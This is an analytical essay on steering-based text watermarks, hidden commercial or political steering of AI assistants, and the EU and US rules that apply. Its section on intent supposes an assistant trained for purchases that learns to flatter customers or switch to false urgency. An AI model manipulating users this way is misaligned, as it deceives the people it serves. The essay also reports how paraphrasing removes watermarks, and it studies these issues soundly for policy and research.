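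A company could use different vectors to tell its deployments apart. The researchers tested up to 20 identities and found that accuracy fell as the number grew but stayed well above chance. They also suggest combining vectors. N vectors, each present or absent, give 2^N combinations, so 33 would be enough to give every person on Earth a separate mark. They have not tested this. If a detector judged each vector correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 33 right for only about 72 per cent of texts. Extra vectors could help correct errors, provided the vectors don't interfere with one another. The researchers mention the privacy risk that a provider could assign such marks to individual customers.

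### Marking sentence structure

In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) chose activation directions that affect sentence structure. They assembled 46,579 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning but different forms, such as active and passive versions, covering 104 features of language. They then used a sparse autoencoder to help find the directions that separate the two forms. For each text, a secret key selects seven directions, and the program adds them to the activations while the model writes. If the text scores too low on the detector, the program tries again, with a limit of four attempts in total.

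On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the detector caught all 100 marked texts from each model, at a false-positive rate of about 2.3 per cent. That rate comes from a bell curve fitted to the same models' unmarked output on the same prompts. People may build sentences differently from Gemma, so the rate for human-written essays could be higher or lower. A teacher would need to know that rate before accusing a student.

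A separate grading model scored marked answers 1.3 points lower for the smaller model and 1.9 lower for the larger. The green list and two related methods lost between 7.5 and 11.5 points, and a SynthID-style tournament lost 2.8 and 0.2. These comparisons used a research toolkit's default settings, and the green-list text was very repetitive, so a carefully tuned green list would probably lose fewer points. Harel-Canada and Sahai also tried their directions on versions of Gemma trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the assistants people use. Detection rates were 99 and 93 per cent, but the loss rose to 4.1 points, possibly because they had found the directions in the base models.

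Replacing or deleting words and shuffling sentences did not reduce detection on the base models. DIPPER cut detection to 12 per cent on the smaller model and 10 per cent on the larger, compared with 56 and 64 per cent for the green list. A program that turns passive sentences back into active ones removes the pattern that the detector measures.

When the researchers replaced their chosen directions with random ones, detection fell to 16 per cent on the smaller model and 1 per cent on the larger. Their results suggest that the choice of direction is essential, although Ardoin and colleagues had good results with random directions.

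### A test that favoured the green list

Pletenev tested whether a mark based on meaning would survive paraphrasing, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. He steered Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B toward formality, positive sentiment or complexity, and used a random direction for comparison. Each model answered 200 prompts three times, in up to 150 tokens. He then used a program to paraphrase the answers and tested whether a classifier could distinguish steered from unsteered text using the unsteered model's activations.

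He reports the results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Stronger steering is easier to detect but makes the text worse, so he compared the methods only at settings where perplexity was at most 1.15 times its normal level.

On the Llama model, the green list reached an AUC of 0.81 after a program paraphrased each sentence separately. The best steering direction, sentiment, reached 0.65. The random direction reached 0.61, above complexity at 0.59 and formality at 0.57, so meaningful directions had little or no advantage over a random one. Paraphrasing with DIPPER narrowed the gap between the green list and sentiment, to 0.65 versus 0.59. On Qwen, DIPPER reduced both methods to nearly chance level, with no reliable difference between them.

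After paraphrasing, neither mark would be much help in judging a single short text, even though the green-list mark has an AUC of 0.81. If the scores for marked and unmarked texts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked texts would catch about 14 per cent of the green-list texts and 4 per cent of the steered ones.

Stronger steering raised the AUC but damaged the writing. At one higher strength on Llama, the random direction had an AUC of 0.86, higher than formality or complexity, but perplexity nearly doubled. Perplexity can also stay low when text is damaged, because repeated words are easy to predict. Steering Qwen toward formality gave an AUC of 0.98 at 1.15 times the normal perplexity, but about one answer in ten got stuck in loops such as "singular and singularly singular". Pletenev excluded such settings.

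He concludes that the classifier was detecting a general disturbance of the text, citing the finding that it worked about equally well at every layer. This is weaker evidence than the result with the random direction, because steering changes the words, and changed words affect every layer of a model that processes the text again.

### Why the results disagree

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect their results.

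| | Ardoin and colleagues | Harel-Canada and Sahai | Pletenev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 to 8 billion | 2 and 9 billion | 1 and 1.7 billion |
| Direction | random, mostly zeros | sentence structure | meaning, or random |
| Longest text | 512 tokens | 200 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Main comparison | two marked copies | marked and unmarked | marked and unmarked |
| Detector | trained classifier | score along the added directions | trained classifier |
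| After DIPPER | 89% right (Llama 8B) | 10–12% caught | AUC of 0.59 |

Model size probably explains part of the difference. Ardoin and colleagues' scores rose steadily with size within the Llama family, and Pletenev tested only models with 2 billion parameters or fewer. But sentence structure worked as a mark on a 2-billion-parameter model, so small models can carry some activation marks.

The type of vector also matters. Pletenev's random vector changed every activation, while Ardoin and colleagues changed about one in 300. In their own comparison, changing fewer activations did less damage for the same detectability. Their texts were also longer than Pletenev's, and their classifier was near chance on the first few tokens and much better on later ones.

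Differences between the detectors may explain the conflicting results for random directions. A trained classifier can use any difference between two sets of texts, including odd phrasing with no obvious connection to the added vector. Harel-Canada and Sahai's detector measures only the directions that the program added, so it will miss any other change a random vector makes to the text. Their random vectors may also have been too weak, since they barely affected the larger model's quality score. None of the three studies ran another's method on its own models, so nobody yet knows how much each difference contributes.

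Pletenev's results are good evidence against using formality or sentiment to mark text from small models. They don't rule out using sentence structure or marking text from larger models, and he doesn't claim they do.

### When a mark also changes the meaning

A detector that uses only the text can find a mark made by steering activations only if the steering changed the words. Readers need to know whether that change affects what they would conclude from the text, and they can't tell this from the word "watermark".

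Sentiment is the clearest case of a watermark that also changes a text's message. At a moderate strength on Llama, Pletenev's sentiment vector could still be detected with an AUC of 0.89 after the text was paraphrased sentence by sentence. It raised perplexity by about a third and made the text conspicuously more positive. A provider that used this vector in an assistant that reviews laptops could truthfully say that the vector helps identify the assistant's text, but the vector would also make the laptops sound better.

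Changing sentence structure can also alter meaning, though it seems safer. Rewriting "The company dismissed 200 workers" as "200 workers were dismissed" leaves out who dismissed them. Harel-Canada and Sahai considered 104 features, including politeness, euphemism, intensifiers such as "very", and modality, for example the difference between "the drug relieves pain" and "the drug may relieve pain". They found that marked texts differed slightly in meaning from the model's usual answers, less than with any other watermark they tested. But an average over many prompts would not show whether the assistant had become more confident about medicines in particular.

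Random vectors might be expected to have little effect on meaning because a random direction barely overlaps with any given direction. With 4,096 activations, the overlap is typically about 0.016, on a scale where 1 means identical. Ardoin and colleagues rely on this when they suggest that the mark can coexist with the content. But a model represents many properties. If there were 10,000 unrelated ones, the largest overlap would probably be about 0.06, and nobody would know in advance which property it involved. Later layers might also amplify a small change. The researchers found no obvious artefacts in the text, but they write that the effects on meaning remain unclear and must be understood before deployment, so that the mark doesn't introduce unintended biases or safety risks.

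A fixed steering vector also pushes the activations the same way at every token of every answer, so even a slight unintended bias can build up across millions of conversations. The biases of a distortion-free watermark change from place to place and largely cancel out. Ardoin and colleagues suggest changing the vector during generation on a secret schedule to make the mark harder to forge. Changing it might also let some of the unintended effects cancel out, although nobody has proved this for steering as they have for distortion-free watermarks.

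They found that random vectors differ considerably in how easy they are to detect and how much they harm the text, and they propose selecting the better ones. A provider could also select for a sponsor's interests, just as it could hand-pick a watermark key, and the chosen vector would still work as a watermark.

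## The view that purpose should decide

Suppose two providers run the same watermark with the same key. One picked the key at random, while the other tested a million keys and kept the one that most often led the assistant to recommend a sponsor's laptop. Inspecting their code and answers would reveal no difference, because both are identical. Most people would still think worse of the second provider because of what it was trying to do.

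The view that purpose should decide makes this reaction a rule. Under that rule, only the first provider's watermark is legitimate.

### Why aims matter

Financial law has a close parallel. Traders routinely place and cancel orders for ordinary reasons. In the United States, a trader commits the offence of spoofing by placing an order they already intend to cancel, so that others see demand that doesn't exist. The order and the cancellation may look exactly like an honest trader's.

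A provider's aims also help predict what it will do next. A provider that searched for a favourable key has a reason to search again when it replaces the model, unlike one that drew its key at random. This should matter to someone who will rely on an assistant for years, even if today's answers would have been the same either way.

A rule about aims can also still apply when techniques change. A ban on secretly moving readers toward a sponsor covers the use of a logit bonus, a steering vector, a hidden instruction or a hand-picked key for that purpose, while a ban on logit bonuses for brand names would miss the other three. The rule about aims also leaves a provider free to use a logit bonus to keep its assistant polite.

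### Whose purpose, and what counts as one

The writers who come closest to this view make purpose one condition among several. Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional as well as covert. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires less. In her account, a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not think of the method as manipulation. A manager who tells engineers to raise laptop sales with whatever settings work, and never asks which ones they chose, could meet Baron's standard while denying that he intended to manipulate anyone.

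Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review these accounts and ask what intent could mean for the AI system itself. They count a system as intending a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about machine minds, and they hold designers responsible either way. They also summarise two more exact definitions:

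- Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call an action intended, roughly, if the system performed it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better by its own model of the world and its own measure of value.
- Ashton, who draws on criminal law, counts a result as intended if the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

A rule that adds 2 to the logit for "reliable" fails Ashton's test because the program only adds a number and cannot foresee any outcome. The company that installed the rule passes because it could have left the rule out, sees the sales figures, expects the rule to raise them, and receives payment from the sponsor.

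The definitions are harder to apply to a system whose influence comes from training. Suppose a company trains an assistant to maximise purchases, and the assistant comes to flatter customers before it recommends anything. The company may not have foreseen this. Whether the system foresaw it depends on its internal model of the world, and Carroll and colleagues point out that language models don't keep such a model in a form that others can readily inspect. They suggest testing indirectly, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. If flattery stopped working and the assistant switched to false urgency, that would suggest more than a habit copied from its training text.

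Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that purpose should decide whether influence is legitimate. Including intent in a definition of manipulation requires a way to measure it, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Leaving it out makes the definition too broad, because a system trying actions at random might once behave manipulatively by accident. They are mainly concerned with influence that no designer wanted. A model can imitate manipulative writing in its training data, and training on human approval can reward an authoritative tone even when the answer is wrong.

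A rule based only on the provider's original aim would miss these cases. Its defenders could reply that the aim changes once the provider learns of the effect. A company that learns that flattery increases its sales, and keeps the flattery, has at least become reckless. But judging companies by what they have learned gives them a reason not to investigate.

### A European ban and an American purchasing rule

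Two recent legal texts treat intention in nearly opposite ways. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if materially distorting people's behaviour is either "the objective, or the effect". The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

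The manipulation ban in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act covered only subliminal techniques, and only if someone used them "in order to" distort behaviour. Legislators later broadened the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the final version applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reaches the same conclusion from the Act's words "effect of".

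The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) largely remove the requirement of intention that the word "purposefully" seems to reintroduce, because they extend the ban to manipulative techniques that a system learns in training. The guidelines call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm, though the harm need not have happened yet. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. The distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains.

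The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and the penalties on 2 August. The guidelines first appeared in February, and the final version is dated 29 July. They aren't binding, but in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, Paul, Weiss expects them to persuade regulators and courts.

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore still write a one-sided speech when a civil servant asks for one.

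In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued memorandum M-26-04 on how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and for a way to report outputs that break the principles. They can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests, but the memorandum discourages them from demanding model weights. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

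| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Executive Order 14319 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | organisations that supply or use AI systems in the EU | developers that sell language models to US agencies |
| Conduct | subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | partisan or ideological judgments in outputs |
| Intention | unnecessary if the technique has the effect | necessary |
| Harm | significant, and actual or reasonably likely | unnecessary |
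| Openness to the user | points toward lawful persuasion | brings the judgment within the exception |
| Main sanction | fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | loss of the contract |

The sponsor's laptop policy could fall outside both texts. It is commercial, so the American neutrality principle doesn't cover it. The European ban covers commercial influence, but a buyer who pays slightly more for a decent laptop hasn't obviously suffered significant harm. Consumer or advertising law might still apply.

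A hidden political frame would violate the American principle if a vendor deliberately built it into a model that an agency buys, but the order doesn't govern the version the vendor offers to the public. The European ban might apply if an assistant trained on users' approval became so agreeable that it encouraged a patient to stop taking medicine. The American principle wouldn't apply in that case, because nobody encoded that judgment on purpose.

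The American order, too, relies on disclosure as well as purpose. It allows a developer to deliberately encode a partisan judgment if users can readily see it. It also directs that vendors be able to comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, but these documents may satisfy the purchasing agency without ever reaching the person who reads the answer.

### Small effects on many people

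Camargo raises a problem for laws that apply only where there is harm. A slight change in wording may have almost no effect on any one reader but a large total effect across millions. Whether hidden steering violates Article 5 would depend on facts such as its purpose, the people affected and the consequences, and Camargo doesn't claim that it automatically does.

Suppose 10 million people each buy a laptop after asking an assistant which to choose, and a hidden policy raises a sponsor's share of those purchases from 10 to 10.5 per cent, or from 1 million laptops to 1.05 million. If the policy put nobody off the sponsor's laptop, about 50,000 buyers switched to it because of the policy. Any given buyer of that laptop has less than a 5 per cent chance of being one of them, so no individual could show that she probably was. If each switcher lost €20, their combined loss was €1 million.

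The AI Act could be read to cover this. Article 5 includes harm to groups, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time. But it is uncertain whether many €20 losses amount to significant harm to a group, and the preamble may refer to harm that a system does to one person over months.

A test based on purpose handles this example better, because the provider's aim concerns the total, which the provider can also measure. An experiment with about 58,000 people in each group, one with the policy and one without, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A large provider could easily run such an experiment, while a single buyer has only her own purchase as evidence. If investigators obtained the results, they would have evidence of both the effect and the aim.

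### How investigators could establish an aim

Readers can't see a provider's aims, and a company that secretly steers its answers is unlikely to say why. Defenders of the purpose view reply that courts routinely infer intentions from documents and conduct. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, because it is so hard to prove. Yet courts still treat intent as key evidence, according to the legal scholar Lauren Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues summarise.

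Courts have also inferred intent behind automated decisions. In 2015, the jury in *United States v. Coscia* convicted Coscia, a trader, of spoofing with a computer program. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Trading records showed that the program completed about a third of its small orders but fewer than one in a thousand of its large ones.

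Similar evidence could exist for language models. A provider might have signed a contract promising a sponsor more mentions, or its engineers might have logged that they tested a million keys and ranked them by sales. The timing of a slant could also be evidence. Camargo notes that a provider can change its runtime policy without changing the model's name. If a slant appeared the week a sponsorship began and disappeared when the sponsorship ended, the provider would have trouble calling it an accident of training.

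The comparison with trading has limits. Exchanges record every order and the account that placed it, so investigators could analyse Coscia's conduct as a whole. Each user of an assistant sees only a few of its answers, and even a large collection of answers may not show which part of the system produced a slant. Someone would need grounds for suspicion before a court ordered the company to hand over its files, and a company that expects such an order can avoid writing down its aims. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional under US law but not under UK law, although they also cite a warning that removing intent from criminal law isn't straightforward.

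If purpose is to decide whether a use is legitimate, providers probably must be required to record how they chose their keys and vectors, what they tested and why they changed a setting. Camargo proposes a signed, tamper-evident log of policy changes. This would show which policy ran, but not whether it was neutral or fair, a limit he notes for attestation generally.

### When people disagree about the aim

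Even a complete record wouldn't settle some cases, because people disagree about how to describe an aim. In Camargo's example of a proposed regulation, an engineer who makes the assistant stress safeguards over compliance costs may sincerely believe she is making it more responsible. An opponent of the regulation would call the same setting partisan. The two could agree on everything she did and thought and still disagree about whether her purpose was legitimate.

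This difficulty appears in the executive order itself, which gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. Supporters of the order see removing such content as a return to neutrality, while opponents see it as a political judgment that the government wants vendors to encode. Either side could accuse a compliant developer of bias.

Judging assistants by their effects instead of their aims wouldn't avoid the dispute. To decide whether an assistant distorted someone's views, a regulator needs a baseline for what that person would have thought without it, and any choice of baseline favours some outcomes over others. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate such "natural shifts" for recommender systems, which choose what people see on platforms such as YouTube. They ask whether the alternative should be random recommendations, a competitor's service or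 no platform at all, and what to do if people would have become more polarised without the system.

A narrower purpose test avoids part of the problem. A regulator could ask whether the provider knowingly favoured one side of a live dispute and hid that from users. The regulator would not have to decide whether the safeguard frame is partisan, and the engineer's sincerity would be no defence. But if telling users about the frame would have made it acceptable, the test depends largely on disclosure.

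A provider may have mixed aims, such as making an assistant warmer both to please users and to sell more products. In some discrimination cases, courts ask whether an employer would have made the same decision without the improper motive. A regulator could ask whether the provider would have kept the warm tone if the tone had not increased sales. Internal experiments might provide an answer, for example if users liked two tones equally and the provider chose the one that sold more.

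### When a mark acquires a new purpose

A provider can also introduce a technique for a good reason and later use it for another purpose. Watermarks are the clearest example, because a mark that identifies machine-written text could also help identify the people who generated it.

*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) presents a watermarking method for customers who can only send requests to a model and read its answers. The customer's program asks for several possible continuations, scores each with a secret key, and keeps the one with the highest score. Several companies in a chain can each add a mark this way, with separate keys and without knowing of one another's marks. A single company can also use several keys at once.

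They warn that watermarks in general may violate privacy, because providers can see where users post a model's outputs and users may be unable to detect this. A provider could find these posts by running the detector over public web pages, using one key for all its customers.

Linking a text to a customer takes an additional step. As the first section described, a multi-bit watermark can encode an account number. Layered keys could also identify the customer, although Bahri and Wieting don't propose this. A provider would mark all its text with one key and add another for each customer. To trace a leaked memo, it would test the memo against every customer's key.

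If a provider checked a text against a million customers' keys, it would wrongly match the text to about 10,000 customers at an error rate of 1 per cent per key. To keep the risk of any false match near one in a thousand, the provider would need an error rate of one in a billion per key. Under the green list described earlier, with 65 per cent green tokens, a text of about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, would be long enough to reach that rate.

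Anthropic's assurance that its mark contains nothing about the user also covers the key, so if true, it rules out both a coded account number and a separate key for each customer. The assurance is compatible with Bahri and Wieting's warning, which is about where marked text turns up rather than what the mark contains. A provider that found marked text on a forum could search its customers' conversations for the same sentences, if it had kept them. The mark would have helped the provider pick out the post, even though it contained nothing about the customer. If someone had given the provider the post, it could have done the same search without a watermark.

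The law can treat purpose as a continuing limit, which partly answers this objection. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. A similar rule for watermarks would require a separate justification for each new use, so an organisation that introduced a mark to identify machine text couldn't start using it to trace whistleblowers without justifying that too, though someone would still have to notice the change.

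Outsiders can do little to check this now. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* notes that Anthropic has not published the technical implementation. Anthropic promises more technical guidance and lets selected organisations, including regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers, use its detector. The detector can indicate that Claude probably processed a text, but it can't rule out that the mark carries other information.

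A SynthID-style mark with a fixed key repeats its choices, so two testers with separate accounts could gather some evidence themselves by sending identical requests. If their answers kept matching even where two words were equally likely, the accounts would probably share a key. If the answers differed, the provider might be using a separate key for each account or changing its keys often. Matching answers wouldn't rule out a code identifying the customer in a small share of the word choices.

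Only someone with access to the code and to the system that assigns the keys, such as an independent auditor or a regulator, could give a firm answer. They would need to repeat the inspection, because a provider could later start giving each customer a separate key without visibly changing the text.

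## The view that disclosure should decide

On this view, whether steering is legitimate depends on whether the company discloses it to users. Suppose an engineer makes an assistant stress safeguards over compliance costs. She may never convince her critics that her aim was neutral, but her company could keep the setting as long as it told users something like "On questions about regulation, this assistant emphasises consumer protection". A rival could offer an assistant that emphasises costs.

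### Why hiding an influence matters

People often take advice from interested parties, and knowing about the interest lets them allow for it. A shopper can discount a salesman's praise for his own company's laptop, but she has no reason to discount the same praise from an assistant she believes is independent. Disclosure also lets her switch to another assistant, and it gives journalists and competitors a claim to check. A disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to decide what a neutral answer would have been, which was the difficulty for rules based on purpose or effect.

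Under this view, a company can also test a policy before adopting it by asking whether it would be willing to describe the policy to the people it affects. A bank that steers its assistant toward formal language could announce this on its website and probably lose no customers. A company that is paid to make its assistant favour one laptop would rather not disclose this, because the policy works best on people who don't know about it.

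Philosophers call this kind of test a publicity principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that principles of justice must be ones that people could accept while knowing that everyone else knew them too. He took the idea from Kant and applied it to the basic rules of a society. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied it to everyday policy in *Nudge* (2008), their book on how the presentation of choices affects what people choose. In their version, a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. They give a practical reason, that secret policies can come out and embarrass the government, and a moral one, that a government which can't defend its policy openly is treating its citizens as tools. They recommend the principle to companies as well.

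In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens identified a weakness in this kind of test. Suppose a government announces that it will put subliminal messages against drinking into television programmes, and defends the policy in open debate. Viewers know about the policy but still can't tell when a message is influencing them. Bovens therefore distinguishes openness about a type of influence from openness about each instance of it, and asks that a watchful person be able, in principle, to recognise the instances. Thaler and Sunstein themselves doubted that announcing subliminal advertising would make it acceptable.

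The objection applies with some force to language models, because steering usually produces sentences that the model might have written anyway. A notice in the terms of service that "answers may reflect commercial partnerships" discloses the type of influence but doesn't help people judge whether it affected the recommendation they are reading. So if disclosure is to decide legitimacy, people have to see the notice when they read an answer, and it has to include enough detail for them to take the influence into account.

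### What European law makes companies reveal

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the main disclosure rule for machine-written text. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them in their own products or work. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* lists four duties.

| Who | In what situation | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
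| Provider | the system talks directly to people | tell them that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| Provider | the system generates or alters text, images, audio or video | mark the output so that software can detect this |
| Deployer | the system reads emotions or sorts people by biometric data | inform the people exposed to it |
| Deployer | publishing a deepfake, or AI text that informs the public on a matter of public interest | disclose that AI generated or altered it |

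The duty to label published text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could run an AI-written report on the national budget without a label, provided an editor had properly checked it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) also lists exceptions to the marking duty for tools that assist with standard editing and systems that don't substantially alter the user's input.

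The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible, but it doesn't specify a marking technique. The practical detail comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. For a file that can carry metadata, the code generally requires both a digitally signed record in the metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content. Text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough.

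The Code exempts very short text but requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A length limit makes statistical sense. In the earlier green-list example, cutting the text from 200 tokens to 50, with the same share of green tokens, would raise the chance of a false match from one in 90,000 to about one in 60. But the exemption also covers many answers that matter to shoppers, since an assistant can recommend a laptop in two sentences. William Fry points out that the Act itself has no exception for short text.

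The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older systems. The fine for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two. About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show that their own methods are adequate.

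### What these duties leave out

Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about laptops already knows that a machine will answer. One hypothetical assistant might have no steering, a second might raise the logit for a sponsor's brand, and a third might play up the burdens of regulation whenever the subject comes up. All three could carry the same notice and watermark, and all would comply with Article 50. The Article uses "manipulated" to describe content that AI has altered, not content that manipulates readers.

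Metadata could in principle include more information, for files that carry it. But the record that Bontcheva and colleagues make mandatory covers only whether AI generated or manipulated the content. They encourage providers to add more detail but leave out anything "business-sensitive", which most companies would probably take to include a sponsorship rule. A provider might also satisfy the marking duty with a watermarking key chosen to favour its sponsor.

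The European Commission says that the Article 50 duties address risks of deception and manipulation, and they plausibly help with some of these. A reader who learns that a machine wrote many of a product's reviews has good reason to distrust them. Learning that a steered assistant is a machine only makes her generally warier. She still doesn't know which way its answers are slanted, so she can't correct for it, just as someone who knows that her bathroom scales are wrong, but not whether they read high or low, can't work out her weight.

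Other laws come closer to requiring the missing information. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms explain, in their terms and conditions, the main criteria their recommender systems use to choose what people see. Camargo treats these provisions as a model for future rules and doesn't claim they already cover every kind of steering. They suit services that rank existing items, such as posts or videos, but an assistant may find, rank and describe products in one paragraph. He suggests that rules could require providers to disclose material runtime policies that systematically favour particular companies, arguments or frames.

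A disclosure rule limited to runtime policies would be easy to evade. Camargo's own proof implies that a differently trained model could produce the same word probabilities without a runtime policy. A provider could therefore train the preference for a sponsor into the weights and truthfully report that it had no policy to disclose. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover any preference the provider knows about, anywhere in the system.

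In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides avoid this problem because they concern the relationship between the endorser and the seller. Under the guides, a reviewer who received a free laptop should say so if readers wouldn't expect the gift and knowing about it could affect how much weight they give the review. Similarly, Camargo proposes that if payment materially influences what an assistant recommends, users should be able to tell the sponsored influence from the rest. The guides interpret a general ban on deceptive practices, so the agency could plausibly act against hidden sponsorship in an assistant without a new law.

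European consumer law may go further. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher ranking. If a court treated an assistant's list of suggested laptops as search results, secretly selling a place on that list would be illegal even without proof of significant harm, which the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires.

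The gap is therefore narrower for paid influence than it would be under Article 50 alone. It remains wide for an assistant that promotes a political position without saying so, if nobody has paid for the promotion and nothing is for sale.

### Sponsorship inside an answer

Camargo calls hidden sponsorship Probability Placement. Besides the effects on mentions and wording described in the first section, he notes that the sponsor's product may keep winning when the user rephrases the question. This makes rephrasing a poor way to check the answer. Suppose a buyer asks a model three times, in different words, which of two laptops is better, and would take three matching answers as confirmation. If the unsteered model is evenly split and its answers are independent, it will pick the sponsor's laptop all three times in about 12 per cent of cases. The bonus of 2 from the earlier example raises the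 chance of each answer favouring that laptop to 88 per cent, and the chance of all three doing so to about 68 per cent.

Influence over word probabilities can be sold openly. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2024), Dütting and colleagues designed a "token auction" for writing advertisements. Each advertiser submits a bid and a language model that writes the way the advertiser wants. At every token, the auction combines the models' probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids. In a simple version, it takes an average weighted by the bids. Suppose an airline bids 2 and a hotel bids 1 for a joint advertisement. If the airline's model gives the word "flight" a 90 per cent chance and the hotel's gives it 30 per cent, the combined chance is 70 per cent.

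Both practices charge for changing the odds of words. Camargo explains that they differ in what is out in the open: advertisers openly take part in a token auction whose purpose is to produce advertising, whereas the user in Probability Placement believes she is getting a general-purpose assistant's own judgement.

A provider that sold influence over an assistant's answers and wanted to disclose it honestly would have trouble deciding which answers to label. Under the earlier policy, which raised a sponsor's share of recommendations from 10 to 10.5 per cent, 20 out of every 21 answers that recommend the sponsor would have done so anyway. The provider could label all 21 with "This company pays us to recommend it more often". That would be true and would tell readers which way to adjust for the bias, although the payment made no difference to most of those answers.

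To label only the answers that the payment changed, the provider would have to run each request twice with the same random numbers, once with the policy and once without, and compare the recommended products. This is closer to what Bovens asks for, but it roughly doubles the computation. It also works less well for detecting changes in tone, because one changed word can alter every later word, so the two versions may differ for reasons that have little to do with the sponsor.

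### What OpenAI promises about advertising

A provider can avoid the labelling problem by keeping advertisements out of its answers, and OpenAI, which launched its advertising platform in February 2026, says it does this. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that ads don't influence the answers, are always labelled "Sponsored" and appear visually separate. Users of the free and Go plans may see ads, while subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans don't. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that the company "will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

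Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would not carry ads, so there are no ads to label. Users still have to trust that nobody pays to appear in its answers.

Promises like these have some value even before anyone checks them. They are public and specific enough to be proved false, so a leaked sponsorship contract would embarrass the company and could expose it to a claim of deception. A company that had promised only "helpful answers" could defend itself more easily.

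OpenAI supports its promise partly by describing how its advertising system works. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, which it uses to look for matching ads. A language model also reads the chat and selects candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the system runs auctions. On this account, advertisers buy space near the answer, whereas a token auction would sell them influence over its wording.

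The ad system runs separately from the one that writes replies, so a failure in the first doesn't delay the second. This is relevant evidence, but it mostly concerns how the conversation affects the ads. The promise is about how advertising affects the answers, and a separate ad system doesn't rule out every such effect. For example, a company could train its model to prefer answers that lead to more clicks on ads, and the model would then need no information about any advertiser when it replied. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, but *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, observes that the company now has something else to optimise for.

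Researchers should be able to get better evidence from the growth in OpenAI's advertisers, from about 20,000 in late August 2026 to more than 100,000 by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. They could count how often ChatGPT recommended the new advertisers' products before and after those companies began advertising, and compare the change with that for similar companies that didn't advertise. If the changes were similar, that would support the promise more strongly than a description of the design does. The comparison would not detect a change that favoured advertised and unadvertised products alike, such as a greater tendency to recommend buying something.

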